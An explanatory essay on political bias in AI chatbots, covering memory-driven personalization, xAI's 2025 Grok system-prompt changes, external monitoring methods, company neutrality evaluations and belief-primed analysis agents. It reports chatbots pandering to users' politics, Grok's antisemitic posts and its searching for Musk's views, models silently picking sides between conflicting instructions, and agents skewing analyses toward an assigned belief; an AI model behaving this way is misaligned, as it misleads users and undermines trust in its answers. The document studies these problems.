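Hagar's strongest results came from memories more directly related to the choice of source. A memory that the user liked a certain publisher put that publisher among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was working on a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised the share of answers citing an article with a false or conspiratorial claim by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 54% of its answers with this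 memory and 24% without it, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. An answer can cite an article without endorsing it, but the memory still affected how often users would come across false claims.

In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT often had less information about who was asking than a stated party. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people, an average of 90 queries each. Two models inferred the participants' politics from these conversations, and 45% of participants judged Claude Sonnet 4 at least somewhat accurate, compared with 71% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The models' explanations of political topics reflected a participant's views more closely only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

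If ChatGPT could identify the politics of only half the Princeton participants, and its answers to the rest did not change, the average shift of 0.10 standard deviations would mean an average shift of 0.20 among those it identified. That is still small, so missing information can explain only part of the difference.

A user's unstated politics can strongly affect a model's answers when the current conversation makes them obvious. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with different political views, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok over several turns without naming their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of the conversations, most strongly with users who held extreme views. A simulated user who keeps arguing about immigration reveals their politics much more clearly than a real user's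 old chats about recipes and spreadsheets would.

The studies also used different products. Törnberg and Schimmel reached their models through an API, a connection for programmers, with no system prompt, while the Princeton team put its questions to ChatGPT with OpenAI's own instructions in place. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) indicates that results from one do not reliably hold for the other. The Princeton team points out that even with memory off, the model often still has access to the user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss some of the personalization.

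Asking Törnberg and Schimmel's questions from the Princeton participants' accounts, with memory on and off, would better distinguish these explanations. A large shift in the answers would mean that the type of question matters most, while a small shift would mean that ChatGPT's memories are a much weaker cue than a stated party.

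## Grok's system prompt in 2025

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly changed the political instructions in the system prompt of Grok, its public chatbot. Users of Musk's social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. Because xAI published many of its prompts and reporters later reran some of them, this is the best-documented case of a company steering a deployed model on contested questions.

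### The instructions, from February to July

In February, X users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

In the next, more visible incident, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects for a few hours on May 14. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a reply in which Grok answered a question about a baseball player's statistics and then discussed attacks on white farmers. South Africa's government says there is no evidence of persecution. According to xAI, someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and the change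 "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company never released the wording.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team, as Kachwala (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*. The prompt it published for replies on X included the line "You are extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. The prompt also told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

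In June, a user complained that Grok had described right-wing political violence as deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added instructions for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated".

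On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic replies. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

xAI's own explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, blames different text. The company said that an update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. After experimenting with the prompt, it singled out three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to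 put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. If that is right, Grok's agreement with extremist users was partly instruction following, because the prompt told it to match the people it was answering.

Outsiders can't fully check this account. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending people doesn't appear in the prompt history xAI had published. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he suggested that the public record should update automatically. xAI removed the published "politically incorrect" line on the day of the posts, which shows that someone suspected the line but doesn't prove that it caused the posts.

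On July 11, the day xAI apologized, the company gave Grok new instructions to act more independently and "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On July 15, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

The sequence is confusing partly because xAI was running several prompts at once. Willison (2025) showed in *Grok*, a July 11 blog post, that Grok 4, released on July 9, still had the "politically incorrect" line. So when xAI restored the line on July 15, at least one other version of Grok already had it.

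### What the New York Times test found

The New York Times asked Grok, through its API, 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, the reporters recreated earlier versions of the chatbot with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates.

By July 11, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, where Grok still leaned left. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved answers sharply left, and that xAI reversed this within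 days.

The number of answers that moved right is weaker evidence of an overall shift to the right than it sounds. Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, which fits the published description. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 would have moved right about one time in six. The split by topic is more informative, because random variation would not usually move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

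Individual answers changed a great deal. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, saying it lacked "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that data suggested the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". This doesn't contradict the claim that had annoyed Musk's supporters in June, since one side could commit more attacks and the other kill more people. A prompt can change whether an answer is based on attacks or deaths without adding data about either.

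Grok's answer about the number of genders changed even faster. On July 8, it said the number was "potentially infinite". By July 11, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said the scientific answer was two. No discovery in those three days could explain the change. If "gender" means a person's sense of identity, there is no obvious upper limit, and if it means the male and female reproductive types, there are two. Each time, Grok adopted one definition and presented the result as fact. A more accurate answer would have given both definitions and explained that the dispute is largely about which to use, and for what purposes.

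This example probably overstates the effect of the July 11 instructions. xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" line on July 8, and Grok's answers then moved sharply left, so the earlier answer may come from its most left-leaning version of the summer. The gender answer also moved right, although answers to social questions more often moved left.

### Instructions that name a direction

xAI presented both July instructions as ways of getting at the truth, and each has a sensible element. A model that avoids a true statement because it might offend someone is less accurate for it, and journalists do make mistakes and have opinions.

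Calling a claim "politically incorrect" means that a certain part of society disapproves of it, whether or not the evidence supports it. In American usage, the term mostly refers to claims that offend the left. An instruction not to avoid any well-supported claim, whoever it offends, would have covered the same cases without singling out one side. Requiring claims to be "well substantiated" helps less than it seems to, because the model has to judge that for itself, using the same training and search results as before.

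The instruction about the media has a different weakness, because it discounts one kind of source without providing a way to check claims or an alternative source. A news report on unemployment may rest on official statistics, and a model that discounts the report may lose the statistics too. If it then turns to posts on X, it replaces one set of biased viewpoints with another that is less edited. A careful reader would keep the statistics, since the instruction applies only to "subjective viewpoints", but the July 11 wording covered "secondary sources" in general.

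### Correction or new slant?

xAI's defenders can reply that Grok already had a direction. The models in the questionnaire studies mostly leaned left with no role, and when Americans judged the major models of summer 2025, they rated Grok the most left-wing, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. If a scale reads two kilos too heavy, subtracting two kilos makes it more accurate, even though the adjustment goes in only one direction.

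A political questionnaire can't settle this, because a correction and a new slant would both show up as a move to the right. Questions with checked answers could. A researcher would need one set on which a claim popular with the left is false, and another on which a claim popular with the right is false. These invented scores show the difference:

| | Correct where a left-wing claim is false | Correct where a right-wing claim is false |
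|---|---|---|
| **Before the new prompt** | 70% | 90% |
| **After a correction** | 85% | 90% |
| **After a new slant** | 85% | 75% |

A correction removes errors that favour the left without changing anything else. A new slant also removes some of those errors, so a few well-chosen examples can make it look like a correction, but it adds errors that favour the right. The Times test measured political position, so it doesn't show how many errors of each kind were removed or added.

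The limited evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that the prompts corrected Grok's answers. A version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without the public prompts gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so the prompts seem to have moved Grok away from the middle. A defender of the prompts could object that those answers resembled ChatGPT's and Gemini's, and that answers that seem neutral may lean left. That objection is somewhat persuasive for economic questions, but it doesn't explain why many answers on social questions moved further left.

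Another change brought Grok's answer into line with Musk's priorities. WUSF (2025) reported that Musk promised a fix by morning after Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and that the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his concerns. The question has no established correct answer, so the change can't have corrected a factual error.

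### What a before-and-after comparison mixes together

Between June and late July, the public Grok's prompt changed, xAI released a new model, and Grok's searches found different posts and articles. Any of these changes could have led Grok to answer the same question differently.

What Grok 4 searched for could affect its answer even within a single day. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's views and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides despite the one-word limit.

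The system prompt did not mention Musk's views. xAI later explained the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company. On July 15, xAI added an instruction that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis". In a note in the prompt, a developer had already promised "a fix to the underlying model", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). If both changes reached users, either could have caused a later improvement.

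The Times's method avoids much of this problem. If the reporters ran every old prompt on the same model, differences between the answers reflect the prompts, apart from random variation. But the test is a less faithful record of what users saw, because a question sent through the API has no hostile thread above it and may reach a newer model than the one in use that day. xAI could separate the causes by running the old and new prompts on both the old and new models with the same saved search results. Outsiders usually can't do this because companies withdraw old models.

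### Watching a deployed model from outside

Outsiders can still detect that something has changed by asking the same questions regularly, but it is hard to tell a real change from the ordinary variation between runs.

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this purpose. They ask a set of general political or religious questions several times and then repeat them later. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each period, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the periods many times and recalculates the similarity:

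p = (shuffles with similarity no higher than the real one) ÷ (all shuffles)

The test compares the similarity of a chatbot's answers from two periods with the similarities found after shuffling the answers between those periods. If the chatbot has not changed, the real similarity should look like the shuffled ones. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a detected change. Kröger and Barkett tried the test on Grok 4 with its published prompt and a version they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. It detected a change in all 37 comparisons in which the prompts differed and in none of the 13 in which they were the same. However, Kröger and Barkett used only one rewritten prompt in these comparisons.

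The method is so sensitive that a typing error in the prompt can trigger a flag, so someone still has to read the answers to see whether the politics changed. With a significance threshold of 0.05, an auditor who runs an independent test every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰), even if nothing changes. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but misses more small changes.

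In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) monitored how chatbots' answers changed over time. For 30 days in September and October 2026, he had versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day in fresh chats. The second run came immediately after the first, so the difference between their scores measured random variation. For Claude and Gemini, this difference was 0.27 to 0.39 points. Scores from consecutive days differed slightly more, probably because he changed the order of the items each day, and the difference grew slowly as the runs got further apart.

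Three changes stood out against this background. Claude Sonnet 5 gave different scores on exactly the six days when it reported a later knowledge cutoff. Mistral's scores shifted when its chat interface changed, and Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores for five days in the week before its successor came out. Users would have seen little or no sign of these changes.

Cheaper methods can run much more often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one that checks the probabilities a model assigns to a single token. Hourly checks of 189 commercial API endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. These checks don't measure how a model answers political questions, but an auditor could use them to decide when to repeat a longer set of such questions.

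Auditors also have to choose carefully what to average. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. On a scale from 0 (most opposed to abortion) to 10 (most in favour of legal access), the averages were 5.10 and 4.72 when refusals counted as 5, which suggests little change. But with strongly liberal users, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 when it took a position, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on the stage of the conversation. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservative users. The data can't show whether xAI intended this. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can rerun its half of the comparison, which was possible only because Timoneda had saved the conversations.

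## Telling a model to be neutral

xAI's 2025 prompts pushed Grok in a particular direction. An instruction to be neutral names no direction, so it can look like the absence of steering. But it is one more instruction, and a model can follow it well and still get the facts wrong. Someone also has to define neutrality before anyone can test for it, and researchers, companies and the US government have defined it in different ways.

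### Asking readers

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College let readers decide what counts as neutral. They asked 24 models from eight companies to answer 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, as Harrison reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Then 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymized answers and judged their slant. They made 180,126 judgments, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

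On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. Participants saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's, where it was about a quarter as strong.

The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance. Participants judged the new answers less slanted and higher in quality, and said they trusted them more. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

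One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and participants saw its answer as left-leaning. A Google model's neutral answer gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. The two answers come from different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the instruction changed either one.

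This study measured how people perceived the answers, not how accurate the answers were. Neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful", and a reader may take these as signs of fairness without checking the arguments. This matters more for factual questions, such as whether executions deter murder, than for the values at stake in the death penalty debate. An answer that misreported the research on deterrence in a careful tone could have scored as well as an accurate one. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that what users find neutral may not be correct.

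### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

Surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so companies use language models as graders. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides bias into five kinds:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's prompt
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
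- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI's definition of neutrality in effect includes following the user's instructions. One-sided coverage doesn't count as bias if the user asked for it, so an essay that argues for open borders on request can be considered neutral. An unjustified refusal to write that essay would count as bias.

The test has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers that OpenAI also wrote.

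OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts biased answers more than charged conservative ones did, but this difference is hard to interpret because the prompts aren't equivalent. In the charged liberal prompt on the border, the user asks why the country is paying for "racist border militarization" while children die. In the conservative one, the user asks why the country doesn't use the military. One of these questions may be harder to answer without taking sides.

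OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, computer code and everything else people ask for. If one response in 200 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones, which is still low but 200 times the published rate.

The grader's standard came from the 2025 Model Spec, so these scores don't show how well OpenAI's models meet the October 2026 revision.

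### One pair of prompts, step by step

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses mirrored prompts, which are identical except for the side they name. Its example is a pair about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Such a pair might ask a model to argue that the Democrats' approach to healthcare is better and, in a separate conversation, that the Republicans' is.

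A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then reads both replies and chooses among three verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. Software records the probability that the grader assigns to the third verdict, as Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains, and the score is

even-handedness = (pairs with a probability of "similarly helpful" above 0.5) ÷ (all pairs)

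The pair fails if the model writes three detailed paragraphs for the Democrats and a few bullet points for the Republicans, but passes if it writes three equally good paragraphs for each, even though each reply is entirely one-sided. The grader also rates each reply separately for refusal and for how far it acknowledges the other side.

Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 such pairs. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but only in 46% of its replies. A model can therefore score high for even-handedness even if most of its replies don't acknowledge opposing views.

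In this comparison, Anthropic tested its own models with the Claude app's system prompt, which included instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt. Some of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from those instructions, though Gemini's score shows that a model can do well without them.

The choice of grader matters too. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, more than the 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the largest gap between the two graders, on Llama 4, to pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. GPT-5 sometimes passed these pairs.

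Accuracy is only a small part of the scoring. The grader considers whether the information is correct in explanations and analysis, but it judges arguments by the evidence offered and how persuasive the reply is. A model could therefore pass by inventing an equally impressive statistic for each party. If the evidence for one side is much stronger, a model that represents it accurately will write a stronger case for that side, which the grader may record as bias.

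### When balance misleads

The US government asks for neutrality and truth separately. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23, 2025. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, federal agencies must buy language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs. The order leaves the details to the White House budget office and allows exceptions for national security systems.

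The order covers models the government buys. According to its text in the Federal Register, the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market but should not buy ones that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The word "intentionally" also narrows the order's reach. A lean that a model picked up unintentionally from its training text would not seem to break the neutrality rule, whereas a system prompt written to favour one party would. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall objected that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias.

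If ideological bias has made a model's answers less accurate, correcting that bias serves both principles. The principles conflict when an accurate answer favours one side. Asked whether vaccines cause autism, a model could give one paragraph to parents who suspect a link and one to the large studies that found none. Every sentence in this balanced answer might be true, yet it could mislead a reader into thinking the question is open.

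Telling models to balance contested questions and give the evidence on settled ones is difficult because people disagree about which are which. Under Anthropic's guidelines, which come close to this rule, Claude should be factually accurate on every topic and represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Someone still has to decide whether a consensus exists and whose views count towards it.

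One good reason to treat more questions as open is the size of a chatbot's audience. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users treats an open question as settled, it misleads all of them in the same direction, and those who never see the other side's evidence have little chance of noticing. Experts also change their minds, as Hall points out when he says that things we now take for facts "may not be facts tomorrow". Readers who get both sides can at least weigh them.

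But many people ask a chatbot because they can't weigh the evidence themselves. If public disagreement were enough to require balance, a campaign could get a model to present any settled question as open by disputing it loudly, whatever the research showed. Harrison notes that a model that never takes a position could reinforce the status quo, so balance may not be neutral in its effects.

The second argument is stronger for factual questions, because a model can describe a minority view without giving it equal weight. It can report that nearly all studies support one conclusion, state the main objection, and explain why most researchers reject it. Readers can then still spot a mistake, which was the main concern of the first argument. This approach won't settle every case, since people also disagree about which researchers to trust.

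The first argument is stronger for value questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* objects that some right-leaning positions conflict with "scientific consensus or universal human rights", so asking for a conservative answer would relativize both. A grader can check the claim about science against evidence. But human rights are a moral commitment, so a company that holds a model to them is choosing a value, though it may have good reasons to do so.

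Hall and his colleagues plan to test whether readers see plainly factual answers as biased. If readers do, a company that trains its models to seem neutral would also be training them to soften correct statements.

### Two verdicts on OpenAI's models

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions and classified the arguments in their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5's answers were the most slanted. According to The Decoder, 80% of them contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

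Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Before Sweden's September election, the team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, had six models write Swedish texts about 107 policy proposals, such as a wealth tax or harsher penalties for gang criminals. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media posts, and three framings, which produced 148,302 texts in total. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each text as supporting the proposal, opposing it, neutral or a refusal. In the neutral framing, OpenAI's chat model wrote neutral texts at least half the time on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more proposals than any other model.

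| | Washington Post | Bruinsma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Answer a US political question in at most 30 words | Write a text about a Swedish policy proposal |
| **Scoring** | Are the arguments left-leaning, right-leaning or both? | Does the text support the proposal, oppose it or stay neutral? |
| **OpenAI's model** | GPT-5.5 | GPT Chat Latest (May 2026 version) |
| **Result** | 80% of answers gave only left-leaning arguments | Mostly neutral texts on 77 of 107 proposals |

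The length of the answers could explain much of the difference. In 30 words, a model can say that higher taxes on the rich would pay for public services, but it has little room for anything else. In a 500-word essay, it can add that some investors might leave the country. The short answer would then count as left-leaning and the essay as neutral, even if the model put the left-leaning argument first both times. Short answers therefore mostly show which argument a model gives first, rather than whether it would include others if it had more room. However, the word limit does not force a model to be one-sided, since Gemini usually included both sides.

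The Post's results also depend on what it counted as left and right. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Many conservatives oppose such conquest too, so an answer against it is weak evidence of a left-wing slant. Even Arya, a model the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Either Gab failed to remove a lean that came from the training data, or the questions made left-leaning answers likely from any model, or both.

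The Swedish test has a different weakness. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". This presupposes that Sweden should, so a model that argues for the euro may only be following the prompt. The results fit this explanation, as no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92, so it leaned conservative on both despite the wording.

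The OpenAI model's neutral texts were only a partial success if the prompts asked for one side. A balanced essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, for example, follows the request less well than a one-sided essay. A few words in the prompt were enough to override the models' neutrality. When the researchers explicitly asked for texts saying that a proposal was a good idea, OpenAI's model complied 83% of the time and Grok 93%. When they asked for texts saying that it was a bad idea, every model complied at least 97% of the time.

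In a press release, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the university describes the models as often ending up near the middle of Swedish politics. This rests partly on a comparison with the eight parties in parliament, whose positions voter guides had coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2. For each party, Bruinsma and colleagues calculated

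distance = average of |model's score − party's position| over 97 proposals

A neutral model would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's positions. A party with strong positions on half the proposals and mild ones on the rest would be 1.5 away, whether left or right. The OpenAI model's distances ran from 1.52, for the Social Democrats and the Center Party, to 1.78, for the Left Party. A nearly neutral model could easily produce these distances, and it would be closest to the parties with milder positions. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between any model's distances to the parties.

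Neither test therefore shows whether ChatGPT is neutral in general. Both also left out the user's earlier conversations, and Törnberg and Schimmel found that a single sentence about the asker can shift a model's answers. Bruinsma says in the press release that the team plans to study the effect of a user's history next.

### Balanced and candid at once

A developer might put both "be balanced" and "be candid" in a system prompt, much as the executive order asks for both neutrality and truth. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle conflicting instructions of equal rank. Their results suggest what could happen when balance and candour conflict, though they did not test that pair.

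The researchers gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles in the same system prompt, with no rule about which took priority. The eight pairs included a conservative and a progressive, a supportive ally and a critic, and an exacting analyst and a plain-speaking explainer. The models then performed ordinary tasks that could bring out either role.

In half of their answers to these tasks, the models did not mention any tension between the roles. But when the researchers asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of their answers, so they could evidently recognize it. In the task answers, the models took one side in 45% of cases, blended the two roles in 30%, presented them separately in 23% and refused in 2%.

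Some of the blended answers also favoured one side, even though they looked like compromises. The main grader, DeepSeek-v3.2, put 35% of them off the midpoint between the two roles, and a second grader put 54% off it, so the exact share depends on the grader.

The pair closest to balance and candour is probably the analyst, whose role was to keep every number and caveat, and the explainer, who would "rather be understood than be complete". The models almost never sided with the analyst, and their answers contained far fewer figures than when they played the analyst alone. If a prompt for balanced and candid answers had the same effect, the answers could fail to meet one of the two aims, and a user who saw only the answer would not know that the prompt had asked for both.

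The models more often took a side in the conflict when the prompt merged both sets of traits into one character without naming the roles, and more often presented both views when it listed two separate roles. Switching between these framings changed the mix of responses almost nine times as much as rephrasing one of them did.

A developer could also remove much of the conflict by saying where each instruction applies. For example, the prompt could ask the model to be candid about whether a tariff raised prices, but balanced about whether protecting the jobs was worth the cost. Lee and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule, so their experiment doesn't show how well models would follow one.

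## AI data analysts given opposite beliefs

A researcher can give an AI agent survey data and ask it to work out whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. The agent is a language model that writes and runs code, reads the output and decides what to try next. In a 2026 experiment, agents whose prompts gave them opposite beliefs drew opposite conclusions from the same data, and reviewers found no serious error in most of the analyses. But when other researchers repeated the immigration part of the experiment with newer models, the effect disappeared.

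An analyst has to choose what to compare, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. These choices form an analysis path, and two reasonable paths through the same dataset can lead to different results.

### Four questions, two beliefs each

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, chose four questions on which published research disagrees:

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
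|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for welfare programmes? | International survey, about 152,000 respondents, 1985–2016 | Anti- and pro-immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | US health survey, 2013–2023 | Anti- and pro-coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | Survey of about 51,000 US high school students | Believer and skeptic |
| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 participants in a microbiome project | Believer and skeptic |

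Each agent received a system prompt with a short statement of belief. The anti-immigration version described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The pro-immigration version described a scientist who wanted the laws relaxed and thought the evidence pointed the other way. Both versions ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither included a request for a particular result.

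Besides stating a belief, both prompts told the agent to trust its own judgment about which findings were most credible, and the instructions for every round of work began "Recall your perspective on this research question." Both groups received these lines, so the lines alone can't explain the difference between the groups, but they may have strengthened the belief's effect.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, and it could see all its earlier results when planning the next round. At the end it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. For each of the four questions, 20 agents were given each of the two opposite beliefs, for a total of 160 reports. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

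For immigration, the agents reported how much the probability of supporting government welfare provision changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Pro-immigration agents tended to report an increase and anti-immigration agents a decrease, and the two groups' averages differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of support. On the other questions, pro-coffee agents found coffee more beneficial than anti-coffee agents did, and believers reported larger effects than skeptics.

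The economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau had already found a similar split among human researchers using the same survey. Across 42 human teams, the gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly each had believed beforehand that immigration reduces support for welfare. The comparison is loose because those teams may also have differed in training or preferred methods, whereas the agents differed only in their prompts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a stated belief can cause such a gap than that beliefs caused the gap among the human teams.

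Nobody knows which side was closer to the truth on the real data. Miao and colleagues therefore created a case with a known answer by shuffling the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year. This broke any real link between immigration and attitudes, so the correct finding was no effect. The two groups still reported opposing results, with a gap of 0.008. A single shuffle can leave a small link by chance, but that would affect both groups equally. Here the belief made the reported results less accurate, even though the prompt asked for rigour.

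### Exploration and selection

Because the agents saved every model they fitted, the researchers could see where the two groups parted. They split the final gap into two pieces:

exploration = (gap in round 10) − (gap in round 1)

selection = (gap in final reports) − (gap in round 10)

In round 1, the two groups had almost identical results on all four questions. The gap widened as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when each agent chose its main finding. Both stages contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

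The agents' notes show how their analyses can diverge. Two agents working on immigration each fitted simple models comparing countries and found small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent described its estimates as "consistently negative" and took them as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that its approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that countries with many immigrants also differ in other ways that could affect attitudes. It decided to compare each country with itself over time instead.

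The second agent's objection is sound, because rich countries attract immigrants and may also have different views on welfare for unrelated reasons. The objection applied equally to the first agent's models, but that agent doesn't raise it in the published excerpt. Neither agent misreported a number, but they differed in how much doubt they applied to an unwelcome result.

Across all the agents' immigration models, the pro-immigration agent's remedy of comparing each country with itself made a positive result somewhat less likely. So the agent probably didn't choose it as a known way to get the answer it preferred. It had found a good reason to distrust one negative result and kept looking, which over ten rounds can be enough to produce a bias.

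The most important choice was how to measure immigration. An analyst can use the stock of immigrants, which is the share of residents born abroad, or the flow, which is the net number arriving each year. Using the stock strongly favoured a negative result, while using the flow favoured a positive one. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used a flow measure were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent. Both measures are reasonable, but they address different questions, because people might react differently to recent arrivals than to immigrants who have lived nearby for decades.

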